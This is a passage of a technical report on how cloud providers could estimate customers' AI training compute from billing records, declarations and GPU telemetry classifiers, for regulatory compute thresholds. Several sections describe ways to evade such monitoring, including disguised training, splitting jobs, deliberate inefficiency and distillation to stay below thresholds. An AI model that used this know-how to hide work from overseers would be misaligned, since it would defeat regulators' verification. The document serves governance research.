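The Composer 2 arrangement adds another problem. If an inference company like Fireworks rents its chips from a cloud provider, the provider will attribute the hours to that company rather than to the developer whose model is being trained. An inference host that never trains a model of its own may therefore do most of the computing for another company's reinforcement learning.

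### Synthetic data, distillation and evaluation

Generation and the training update are usually minutes or hours apart in reinforcement learning, but they can be months apart with synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Poolside built a pool of about 4.4 trillion synthetic tokens for its Laguna XS.2 model, and the pool made up about 13% of the training mix. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes several ways of producing it, from simple rewording of existing documents to longer processes in which some models write text and others check it.

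The compute this takes depends on the size of the model that writes the text. Laguna XS.2 has about 3 billion active parameters, so training it on 30 trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A model of the same size would need about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP to generate 4.4 trillion tokens, or about 5% of the training compute. A model with 30 billion active parameters would need ten times that, or about half of the training compute. These estimates leave out the compute for reading the original documents and for writing text that the filters then rejected.

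Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Before reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on about 217 billion tokens from published datasets containing answers by DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, generated all of those tokens, it used about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. One pass of training on them took about as much compute, because INTELLECT-3 has only 12 billion active parameters.

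Almost none of that generation would appear in Prime Intellect's compute total, because Nvidia and another group had already produced the datasets. A developer can therefore benefit from much inference that its own cloud provider never sees. Ansari notes that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK cannot independently check whether developers have used distillation to stay below a compute threshold.

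A developer can also buy answers from another company's model. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The compute for those exchanges would not appear in MiniMax's total, and it would look like serving to a cloud provider.

Evaluating a model during training also uses inference. Prime Intellect tested INTELLECT-3 on five sets of problems every 15 steps to see whether it was still improving, and Poolside automatically tests unfinished models in every training experiment. Developers also use models to choose training problems. Senghaas and colleagues measured how hard their maths, programming, science and logic problems were by having small models attempt each one 8 or 16 times. That comes to about 890,000 answers, the same number as in about 218 steps of the later reinforcement learning, although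 each answer took much less compute because the models were smaller.

### Weight updates, inference for development, and serving

A customer's AI computing therefore falls into three categories: weight updates, inference for development, and serving. Weight updates are training in the strict sense, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Inference for development includes rollouts, model-based scoring, synthetic data, answers for distillation, and evaluation.

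Weight updates and inference use hardware differently. An update normally needs a backward pass, extra memory for gradients and optimizer state, and, in large runs, a constant exchange of gradients between chips. Inference needs none of these, so hardware measurements could in principle distinguish the two.

Those measurements would have to be frequent when the same chips do both jobs. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of generation with a leading 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. A customer that trained such a model for a month could switch between inference and updates more than a thousand times, but a monthly bill would show only the total accelerator-hours.

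Whether inference counts as development or serving depends on its purpose. Poolside uses the same software, Atlas, to answer customers, run evaluations, support its own staff and generate rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues describe a system, ROSE, that borrows idle serving chips for rollouts, so a chip can switch between serving and development while doing the same kind of calculation.

The same inference can also have different purposes for different companies. The exchanges that MiniMax collected were serving for Anthropic but development for MiniMax. The purpose can also change later, if a company trains a model on its past conversations with users. Hardware measurements alone cannot classify these cases, because the classification depends on how someone uses the text.

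## What billing records and service types reveal

A cloud provider always knows how many accelerators a customer rented and for how long. But it can only be sure whether the customer used them for training or inference if it runs the software itself. The customers with the largest compute totals usually run their own software, so billing records leave most of their accelerator-hours unclassified.

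Heim and colleagues studied privacy policies and interviewed providers to find out what data providers already collect. They all keep customer details and billing data, and they monitor power use and traffic between servers to keep their data centres running. Some also measure how busy the chips inside each server are. Providers generally cannot inspect a customer's code, training data or model. A customer can fake much of its identity information, but it can hardly alter the billing data, because the provider allocates the machines.

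### Four kinds of service

With a managed model interface, the customer sends prompts to a model the provider runs. The provider knows which model answered, how many tokens it processed and that all the work was inference. It doesn't know whether the customer showed the answers to users or trained another model on them, as MiniMax did with Claude's answers. Heim and colleagues leave these services out of their definition of a compute provider because the customer gets access to a finished model, not hardware. Some providers also host a customer's own model on accelerators reserved for that customer. The hours on those accelerators belong in the customer's compute total, and the provider knows they are inference.

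With a managed training service, the customer supplies data and the provider's software trains the model. The provider usually knows the model's size (*N*) and the number of training tokens (*D*), so it can use the 6 × *N* × *D* rule instead of estimating FLOP from chip-hours. For example, fine-tuning all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But some services sold under this name only start a program that the customer wrote and switch off the machines when it ends. That program could be running inference to generate synthetic data, so the label "training job" is weak evidence that the compute went to training.

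A virtual machine is all or part of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The customer chooses which programs to run, while the provider's software, called a hypervisor, runs underneath and divides up the hardware. The provider knows the type and number of accelerators and when the customer started and stopped each machine. It may be able to measure chip activity through the hypervisor, but it does not normally know what program is running.

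A dedicated cluster is a group of linked servers that one customer rents, often for months. The customer may take the servers as "bare metal", without the provider's hypervisor, and manage all the software. The provider still controls the network and can measure power use, but Heim and colleagues note that it has difficulty measuring chip activity on bare metal. Large AI jobs usually run on hardware reserved for one customer, so the provider may have the least information about the largest contributors to a compute total.

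A customer's reason for ordering a cluster is weak evidence of how it later uses the cluster. The chief executive of CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, said in its *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that its infrastructure could move "back and forth seamlessly between training and inference". By May 2026 he was describing a platform for training, inference and AI agents, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

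### The coarse method

Heim and colleagues propose a simple first test that needs only billing data: what type of chips the customer rented, how many, for how long and with what network. In 2024, they considered an order for tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network a sign of large-scale training. The length of the rental shows whether the customer had enough compute for a run above a given threshold. They treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, and also suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing.

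The type of chip is only weak evidence of how a customer uses it. An order for Nvidia's H20s suggests inference but not specifically serving, because developers also use them for rollouts. The same chips can also be used for both training and serving. The Chinese developer DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on H800s in 2025 and moved some of those machines to research and training at night, according to a DeepSeek description that Atlas Cloud republished.

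The number of chips is more useful if the provider knows how many work on one job. A large training run links thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that efficient inference needs only dozens to a few hundred closely linked chips, because separate copies of a model can work independently. But a company with many users runs many copies, so it can rent as many chips in total as a company that trains models. A small order does not rule out training, since a developer can fine-tune a small model on a single server.

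Rental duration helps distinguish training from inference when a customer rents machines on demand, which providers may bill by the second or by the hour. If the number of machines rises every morning and falls every night, the customer is probably serving users. A customer that reserves a cluster for months pays for every hour, so its bill looks the same whatever it runs. A rental that continues for years suggests serving, but it could also cover a series of training runs.

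A slow network is stronger evidence against large-scale training than a fast network is for it. In training, groups of chips that work on different text have to combine their gradients, the calculated changes for every weight. One full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B is 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Inference produces far less data. In the SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), each server generated about 22,300 tokens per second, or only 0.7 megabits per second at four bytes per token. Sending one set of Llama's gradients at that speed would take about 105 days.

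Scher and Thiergart propose using this gap to prevent large training runs. Inspectors would check that chips are in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. A cloud provider that rented out such a cluster could be fairly confident that the customer was not using it for a conventional large training run. The customer could still produce rollouts for a training run elsewhere, and better methods for training over slow links would weaken this evidence.

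Fast links between servers have become weaker evidence of training because operators now spread one model across many servers for inference. The SGLang team used 96 H100s in 12 linked servers to serve a DeepSeek model. The model is a mixture of experts, and the software places different experts on different chips, so data must travel between servers as the model processes each token. A provider that took any group of linked servers as a sign of training would have misclassified this system. But 96 chips is within the range that Scher and Thiergart gave for inference in 2024, and a single job that uses ten thousand linked chips is still strong evidence of training.

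Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to communicate little with the outside, whereas serving needs a constant exchange of prompts and answers. The total amount of data can be misleading because text is compact. In the earlier example, at four bytes per token, the training company's 41 trillion tokens come to 164 terabytes and the serving company's 31 trillion to 124, if each token crosses the network once. The timing and direction of the traffic are more useful, because a training company can load its text before the run, while a serving company has to receive prompts and send answers continuously. Reinforcement learning can look like serving here too, if the model uses outside websites or tools during its rollouts.

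### Load, precision and other signals

Sources disagree about whether a steady load means training or inference. Heim and colleagues expect chip utilisation to be constant in training and variable in inference. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes training power as "bursty" and inference power as "sustained", though this is a qualitative judgement. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company can recognise large training runs because power use jumps when they start and stop, while it changes gradually for inference.

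These descriptions are compatible if they refer to different timescales. A training run can draw roughly the same power each day while its power use still fluctuates from second to second, because thousands of chips calculate together and then wait for data together. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, during which power use changed suddenly by tens of megawatts. Serving many users evens out the short fluctuations because requests arrive at different moments, but demand still follows people's waking hours.

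Daily cycles therefore suggest that a load is serving users, but their absence proves little. In *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026), a simulated inference load varied more over the day than training did but still averaged 92% of its peak. A company can also fill the quiet hours with other work. DeepSeek did this, so the total load on its chips could have stayed almost flat even though its serving followed a daily cycle. Fluctuations within a second can also mislead. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), when inference requests came in regular pulses, every detection rule classified at least 97% of the traces as training.

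Scher and Thiergart list the differences that might separate training from inference without access to the code. They call the list speculative.

| Signal | Expected difference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Links between groups of chips | Training exchanges gradients; inference mainly exchanges tokens | New methods can train over slower links |
| Simultaneous changes | Thousands of chips start, stop or save a training run together | An operator can add servers gradually |
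| Utilisation | Inference alternates between reading prompts, which keeps the chips busier, and generating text | An operator can make training less efficient, perhaps at 20% extra cost |
| Power draw | Should follow utilisation | It may follow utilisation only loosely |
| Direction of data between chips | Training also sends data backwards through the model's layers | Enforcing one direction probably needs special network equipment |
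| Traffic inside a server | Patterns may show how the software divides the work | Training and inference both use fast links here |
| Number of accelerators | Large training runs use thousands for many days | An operator can split one job into several |
| Numerical precision | Training supposedly needs more precise numbers | Developers also train at low precision |
| Changes to weights in memory | Only training changes them repeatedly | It is unclear how anyone would monitor this |

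Scher and Thiergart were looking for ways to catch governments that secretly break a treaty, so some of their objections matter less for cloud customers. They give the number of accelerators a low rating because one government could control every job in a data centre and disguise a large job as many small ones. A cloud provider's customers are separate companies, and most have no reason to hide what they are doing, so for them the size of a job is still useful evidence.

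Numerical precision is a poor signal for telling training from inference, even when customers are honest, because both can use low-precision numbers. Scher and Thiergart point out that Inflection AI was already training a large model with 8-bit numbers in 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes training that combines 8-bit with more precise arithmetic. DeepSeek then served V3 with the same formats, using 8-bit for most large multiplications and 16-bit for the core of the attention calculation. A provider that looked only at number formats could not have told V3's training from its inference. Heim and colleagues instead use precision to separate AI from scientific computing, which usually needs more precise numbers.

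### Estimating a range from one month's bill

Suppose a customer uses 2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month across several of one provider's services. The provider has only its billing records.

| Service | Accelerator-hours | Share | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting the customer's own model on 250 accelerators | 180,000 | 9% | Serving |
| Fine-tuning with the provider's software | 120,000 | 6% | Training |
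| Virtual machines, rented on demand | 260,000 | 13% | Unknown |
| Dedicated cluster of 2,000 accelerators | 1,440,000 | 72% | Unknown |

The provider can classify only 15% of the hours as training or serving. Depending on what the unknown hours were used for, training accounts for 6% to 91% of the total and serving for 9% to 94%. The two need not add up to 100%, because the unknown hours could also include inference for development, such as rollouts. The lower limit for serving assumes that the hosted model was used for serving, but the provider knows only that it ran inference. If the customer used it to write synthetic data instead, the lower limit falls to zero.

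Weaker evidence can narrow the range. If the number of virtual machines rises each morning and falls each night, the provider might classify them as probable serving. Training would then take between 6% and 78% of the total, and serving between 22% and 94%. The provider should report this range separately, since it depends on a guess about the daily cycle. The range stays wide because the dedicated cluster's 2,000 linked accelerators could run one training job or serve 20 copies of a model on 96 chips each, with 80 left over.

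Whether the width of the range matters depends on the threshold. Even if training took 91% of the hours, 1.82 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation would come to about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 3% of 10²⁶. A provider checking only whether the customer had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP that month would not need a narrower range. But if a due diligence tier began at a million training hours per month, the customer could be far below that threshold or well above it.

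### What a declaration adds

A declaration is a customer's statement of what it plans to run or has run. It can include what billing records lack, such as whether a model is generating answers for users or for reinforcement learning. Heim and colleagues suggest requiring declarations only from customers whose hardware could efficiently train a leading model. The provider would first verify the customer's identity, then ask about the intended use of the cluster and about any sufficiently large job. It would compare the answers with automated measurements and investigate if they disagreed or the result was uncertain.

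Suppose the customer in the example declares that it trained a model on 1,500 of its cluster's accelerators for 20 days and used the rest of the cluster's time for serving. Training then took 720,000 of the cluster's accelerator-hours, and serving took the other 720,000. If the virtual machines were also used for serving, training accounts for 42% of the customer's total and serving for 58%.

The provider can check parts of this without seeing any code. Its network records should show 1,500 accelerators exchanging large amounts of data for 20 days, and its power records should show a change when the run began and ended. During serving, the provider would expect chips to work in smaller groups, with regular external traffic. A customer that declared no training but kept 1,500 chips exchanging large amounts of data for weeks would have to explain why.

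The provider can also check whether the declared model fits the declared hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, 720,000 hours provide at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the customer says it trained a model with 20 billion active parameters on 8 trillion tokens, the 6 × *N* × *D* rule gives 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a plausible utilisation of 37%. If the customer had declared only 2 trillion tokens, utilisation would be 9%, and the provider should ask whether the run was unusually inefficient or some of the hours went to something else.

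This test has a wide margin of error. Scher and Thiergart note that software often repeats calculations during training to save memory, so chips might perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that the customer declares as 10²⁵. An honest customer would then appear to have used too much compute, and a dishonest one could blame repeated calculations for hours it spent on undeclared work.

A declaration also makes measurements easier to interpret, because the provider can check whether the chips are doing the declared work instead of having to recognise every possible kind of training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector get temporary access to the code, watch the operator run its usual permitted jobs and record the power use and network activity. If later readings matched these baselines, the inspector would not need to see the code again. A large change in the readings or a major software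 update would trigger another inspection, so a developer that often changes its software would need frequent inspections.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests two kinds of detector on measurements of the electric current a chip draws. One learns only what the declared work looks like, while the other learns from labelled examples of training, as do the classifiers in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

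As a stronger check on a declared training run, an inspector could repeat small parts of it and compare the resulting weights with saved copies, but the customer would have to hand over its data, settings and weights. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, which they thought could take one to six years to develop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative in which protected areas of the hardware let a customer prove specific facts about a job without revealing its code or data.

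The declared serving hours are harder to verify, because reinforcement learning rollouts can look like serving. Repeated transfers of large files from the chips declared as training would point to rollouts, while prompts from many outside addresses would point to users. The provider could also ask for records of tokens sold. A company that offers its model free would need to show usage records instead.

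## Classifying workloads from accelerator telemetry

Telemetry can narrow the range of estimates that billing records allow. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari describe software that read nine basic measurements from Nvidia GPUs once a second and told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The errors barely change the estimated training share for a customer that trains a lot, but they can more than double it for one that trains very little. The tests covered only single servers and did not include reinforcement-learning rollouts, which the software would probably classify as inference.

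### How a classifier works

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories based on labelled examples. To sort AI workloads, it uses counters, which are readings of a chip's own operation, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Nvidia's GPUs report them through a standard interface, the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). The readings contain none of the customer's code or data.

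Building and testing a classifier takes five steps:

1. A monitoring program samples the counters at regular intervals while a chip runs jobs whose type the researchers already know.
2. The software cuts each recording into short windows, for example of 30 seconds.
3. For each window, it computes features, which are numbers that summarise the readings. Examples are the average power draw, how much the power varied, and how closely each reading resembled the one five seconds earlier.
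4. An algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the windows labelled "training" from the rest. This is called fitting the classifier.
5. The researchers run the classifier on jobs that they kept out of step 4 and count its mistakes.

The result of step 5 depends on how new the test jobs are to the classifier. Two windows from the same run look almost alike, so a classifier can score well by matching a test window to others from the same run. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all the windows of each run on the same side of the split. A harder test leaves every run of a particular program out of the training set. This is closer to a cloud provider's situation, because its customers run programs for which it has no labelled examples.

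### Why training leaves a mark

A large training run's power draw rises and falls rhythmically because the chips alternate between calculating together and combining their gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses published measurements to model this cycle as repeating about once a second, with calculation filling 55% to 80% of it and power dropping by about 30% while the chips combine gradients. Generating text for users also proceeds in steps, but the server adds and removes requests at every step, so the paper models it without a fixed rhythm.

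The rhythm is much fainter on a single chip, which has no other chips to exchange gradients with. On one A100, the same study found that power varied by only a few watts in a draw of about 370. Slow sampling also makes the rhythm harder to detect. In the study's simulations of a whole data centre, a meter detected nearly all training runs at two readings a second, but only a third at one reading a second. NVML readings taken once a second can show that a chip's power varies, but they cannot follow a one-second cycle. Much faster measurements reveal more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), which used an external probe on an H200, found that the optimizer update made training particularly easy to recognise.

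Training and inference also differ in average power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the maximum power unused, because many chips peaked at the same time. Inference left about 21% unused, although individual servers also had high peaks. Fleet-wide figures are a weak guide to a single customer, whose inference servers may be unusually busy.

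Training on a token takes three times as much computation as running the model on it, so Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is the hardest trace of training to remove. But total energy cannot separate training from inference, because a provider does not know how many tokens a chip has processed. Training on one million tokens takes as many operations as reading three million tokens of prompts.

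Memory use can also help distinguish training from inference. For a model with 16 gigabytes of weights, training normally adds 16 gigabytes of gradients and, with the widely used Adam optimizer, often another 64 gigabytes of running averages. However, inference servers often reserve most of their spare memory for users' conversations, so the total in use can look similar. Changes in memory use over time may distinguish the two better than the total does.

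Exchanging gradients also creates traffic between chips, but NVML's basic counters capture only part of it. They measure traffic over PCIe, which connects a GPU to the rest of the server, but not over NVLink.

A simple way to combine such clues is to compare the amount of arithmetic a chip does with the amount of data it fetches from memory. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, and the chip performs two FLOP with it for every token. A chip generating the next token for 32 users at once therefore performs about 32 FLOP per byte of weights fetched. A chip processing a 4,000-token prompt performs about 4,000 FLOP per byte, and so does a chip in the forward pass of training on a 4,000-token text.

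This ratio separates training from token generation but not from prompt processing. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. They concluded that a classifier has to use how readings change over time.

### The MIT Supercloud challenge

Early work on classifying jobs was mostly meant to help computer centres match jobs to suitable hardware, not to support regulation. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released labelled recordings from a research cluster at MIT and invited others to build better classifiers.

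The recordings cover 3,430 jobs on servers with two Nvidia V100 GPUs each. The task is to use about 60 seconds of seven GPU readings to identify which of 26 neural network designs a job is using. The best of the first classifiers reached 93.0% accuracy. It used only 28 numbers per recording: seven for how much each reading varied, and 21 for how each pair of readings moved together.

Tang and colleagues' best accuracy fell to 83.2% when they used the first 60 seconds of a job instead of 60 seconds from the middle. They suggest this is because jobs begin by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every network. A provider that classified jobs only when they started would have the same problem.

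The challenge shows that a few coarse readings carry a lot of information, but it did not test whether they can separate training from inference, because every labelled job was a training job. Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that classifiers can tell AI from other computing, but it did not test that either. The 93% may also be too high, because jobs that used several GPUs produced several recordings, and Tang and colleagues do not mention keeping each job's recordings together when they divided the data for testing.

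### Training against everything else

Rahman and Tajdari tested the question that matters for a compute total: whether a chip is training a model. They used nine NVML counters, sampled once a second:

- the share of time the GPU was busy
- the share of time its memory was busy
- memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- data sent and data received over PCIe

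Nvidia calls the first counter "GPU utilisation", but it measures only whether the chip was running any program. A chip can be busy 100% of the time and run at only 5% of its peak speed.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, a data-centre chip.

| Type of work | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image and language models, fine-tuning, and models of up to 70 billion parameters spread across several GPUs |
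| Disguised training | 421 | Training altered to look like inference or non-AI work |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, plus image classification, speech recognition and image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips |

The software computed 166 features for each window. The classifier was a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a window by comparing a series of features with cut-off values, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the chip was training. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, fitted the forest on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. All the windows from a run stayed in the same group.

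With 30-second windows, the results were:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Recall | Share of training windows classified as training | 98.9% |
| Specificity | Share of other windows classified as not training | 96.94% |
| False-positive rate | Share of other windows wrongly classified as training | 3.06% |
| Precision | Share of windows classified as training that really were | 97.4% |

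Accuracy depended partly on the choice of algorithm. A different method based on decision trees reached 98.1%, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached 89.8%. Shortening the windows barely reduced accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows.

These rates include the disguised runs, so they do not directly describe honest customers. On ordinary work alone, the classifier made no mistakes on new runs when its examples included all nine GPU models. But when Rahman and Tajdari left one workload at a time out of the examples, average accuracy on the missing workload was 97.6%. That figure is more realistic for a provider whose customers write their own software. The disguised runs were all training, so all the false positives came from undisguised work. Fitting the classifier to catch disguised training may have caused some of them by making it more likely to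 label ordinary inference as training.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on each of nine GPU models after fitting it on the other eight. It scored 100% on every model except the B200, where it scored 99.8% according to their table and 99.4% according to their text. These scores are mostly higher than those from fitting and testing on a single GPU model, which ranged from 95.1% to 100%. One likely reason is that the same programs ran on many of the GPUs, so the data used for fitting probably included much of the work run on the held-out model.

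A classifier's accuracy also depends on which GPUs its examples came from. A classifier fitted on one data-centre GPU was more than 90% accurate on the others, but classifiers fitted on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A provider would therefore want labelled recordings from several data-centre GPU models before applying a classifier to a new one.

### What more detailed counters cost

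Reading NVML counters does not measurably slow a job, but more detailed measurements can slow it greatly. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for diagnosing slow programs. The tool measures each of the small programs, called kernels, that make up a GPU job. Rahman and Tajdari put the tool's overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

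They also report that WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. This is not comparable with their own 98.2%, because WAVE distinguishes between kinds of inference. WAVE's main tests check whether a model is at least or at most a claimed size, according to the paper's software repository, sept-usc's *Wave*.

Knowing a model's size and the number of tokens would help a provider estimate FLOP. Measuring only a small sample of the work would limit the overhead. If a provider used Nsight Compute on 0.1% of a job's work, an overhead of 1,200% would add 1.2% to the running time, and 5,300% would add 5.3%. Sampling would be harder in a large training run, where slowing one chip can make thousands of others wait.

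Some counters fall between these extremes. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager can report how often each type of arithmetic unit is active and how much data crosses NVLink. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of these readings from Perlmutter, a US research supercomputer. The system sampled every chip in use every 10 seconds, and the final dataset covered 75,703 jobs.

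The readings did not include job numbers, so Cankur and colleagues matched them to jobs using the scheduler's record of which servers each job used and when. A cloud provider could similarly use its allocation records to match readings to customers. Cankur and colleagues then sorted the jobs by whether arithmetic or memory speed limited them, and found that memory speed limited 81%. This division does not separate training from inference, because arithmetic speed limits the prompt-reading stage of inference and scientific programs can fall into either group.

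Their method would still help a provider estimate FLOP. It multiplies the share of time an arithmetic unit is active by the unit's peak speed. If the units that do most AI arithmetic on an H100 were active 10% of the time, the chip would perform roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a quarter of what a provider would record if it assumed 40% utilisation. For the serving company in the earlier example, this would lower the estimate from 10²⁶ FLOP to the true 2.5 × 10²⁵. The estimate would still be rough because the activity counter does not show which number format the chip is using.

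### From accuracy to the error in a total

An accuracy of 98.2% does not mean that a customer's training share will be within 1.8% of the truth. The classifier misses some training hours and wrongly adds some other hours, so the share it reports is:

**observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)**

Suppose training takes 10% of a customer's accelerator-hours. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier finds 98.9% of those hours, or 9.89% of the total. It also counts 3.06% of the other hours as training, which adds 2.75% of the total and brings the reported share to 12.6%.

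| True training share | Share the classifier reports | Share of reported training that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 40% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 78% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 97% |
| 90% | 89.3% | nearly 100% |
| 100% | 98.9% | 100% |

The relative error is largest for customers that mostly serve, because they have the most hours that the classifier can mistake for training. At a true share of about 74%, the two kinds of error cancel out. The last column shows why the study's 97.4% precision would not carry over to customers that mostly serve. Training made up more than half of the study's windows, but at a customer that trains 2% of the time, most of the hours classified as training would be something else.

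The serving company in the earlier example trained nothing, but the classifier would label 2.1 million of its 70 million accelerator-hours as training. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% of a 10²⁶ threshold. But if a due diligence tier began at a million training accelerator-hours a month, a company that kept about 45,000 accelerators running for its users would exceed it through false positives alone.

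If the provider knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them by solving the same equation for the true share:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)**

For the customer with a reading of 12.6%, this gives (0.1264 + 0.9694 − 1) ÷ (0.9890 + 0.9694 − 1), or 0.0958 ÷ 0.9584, which is 10%. For the reading of 5.0%, it gives 2%.

The provider could also change how high a probability the classifier must give before a window counts as training. A higher threshold reduces false positives but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to prefer this, to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Changing the threshold would change both error rates, so the provider would have to measure them again before using the correction.

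### When one customer gets most of the errors

The correction works only if the error rates measured in the tests also apply to the customer. Those rates are averages over many programs, but a customer may run the same program on thousands of chips for months. If that is an inference program whose telemetry looks like training, the classifier will mislabel it repeatedly.

Suppose ten customers of equal size each spend 2% of their hours on training, and all the false positives come from one of them. The average false-positive rate is still 3.06%, but the rate is zero for nine customers and 30.6% for the tenth.

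| | Share the classifier reports | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly over all ten | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Nine customers without false positives | 2.0% | −1.1% |
| The tenth customer | 32.0% | 30.2% |

The correction replaces a correct figure with an impossible one for each of the nine customers, and it hardly helps for the tenth. The average over all ten is still 2%, so the method could give a good estimate for a provider's whole business while failing for individual customers.

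Programs that do only one part of inference could cause such a cluster. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a detector trained only on token generation flagged every prompt-reading and idle window, although nobody was cheating. Some operators read prompts on separate machines, and a classifier trained without examples from such machines could misclassify all of them.

Collecting more data does not solve this. One accelerator produces 86,400 separate 30-second windows in a month, more than three times as many as in Rahman and Tajdari's entire study. But windows from one program are nearly repeats of the same measurement, so averaging over them is much less precise than it would be if their errors were independent.

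Measuring the error rates for each customer would be better. In the earlier billing example, the provider could run the classifier on the hosting and fine-tuning hours, whose use it already knew, and count the mistakes. If the classifier labeled 12% of the hosting hours as training, the provider could use a specificity of 88% for that customer instead of 96.94%. This assumes that the customer's software on its dedicated cluster behaves like the hosted model, which it may not.

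Whole jobs can also be classified by a majority vote of their windows. If errors are scattered, a job with thousands of windows will almost never be misclassified, and the 3% error at a company that only serves models would disappear. But if errors cluster in particular jobs, the vote can misclassify all of a job's hours. Voting also fails for jobs that mix training and inference, as reinforcement learning does.

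### Larger clusters, real customers and other chips

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs, all in the same server, while the training run in the earlier 10²⁶ FLOP example used 32,500. Their 1,404 runs took about 65 hours, or less than three minutes each on average. Cankur and colleagues removed jobs shorter than three minutes from their data because such jobs usually contain too little to analyse, although their readings were also ten times further apart than Rahman and Tajdari's. A training run that lasts for months includes saving copies of the model, hardware failures, restarts and tests of the unfinished model, which a classifier fitted on short runs may handle badly.

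Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their workloads did not include serving many users at once, which is a more serious gap for a compute total. Their inference runs show that the classifier can recognise a model generating text or classifying images, but not how it would perform on a busy public service, where prompts arrive at random and the load changes through the day. A provider that wanted to exclude serving from a customer's total would need that result most.

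Training on large clusters could be easier to recognise than training on one server. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several GPUs, even without prior examples of the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to NVLink traffic patterns between GPUs. None of their nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have detected it indirectly, for example through its effect on power. A provider that measured this traffic, or traffic between servers, would have stronger evidence.

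The rhythm in power use should also be stronger on a large cluster, because thousands of chips pause together. But according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, machines that only read prompts, or that run inference on large batches of stored text, may have a similar rhythm. The study's data-centre results are simulated. A meter for the whole building is also of limited use for checking a customer, because it can show that a training run is probably under way but cannot reliably show which run the signal comes from or how large that run is.

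Testing a classifier on real customers' jobs would require recordings with reliable labels. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* describes one possible starting point, a set of Shanghai AI Lab records that covers 880,000 jobs over six months of 2023, including pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. A test would also need detailed chip readings from those jobs.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020, and they list Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, and GPUs from AMD and Huawei as future work. A classifier that worked only on Nvidia hardware would leave part of Anthropic's compute unclassified, for example. Other manufacturers' chips have comparable readings, but the high scores on unfamiliar Nvidia GPUs do not guarantee success on a chip with a different design.

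### What a classifier would make of rollouts

Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement-learning rollouts in their main list of workloads or in their appendix's list of disguises. Their results therefore do not show how the classifier would treat rollouts, which make up a large part of development compute.

The classifier would probably label machines that only generate rollouts as inference, because they do the same calculation as a server that answers users. That label is accurate in that these machines do not change any weights, but a provider would be wrong to subtract their hours as serving, because the rollouts are used for training.

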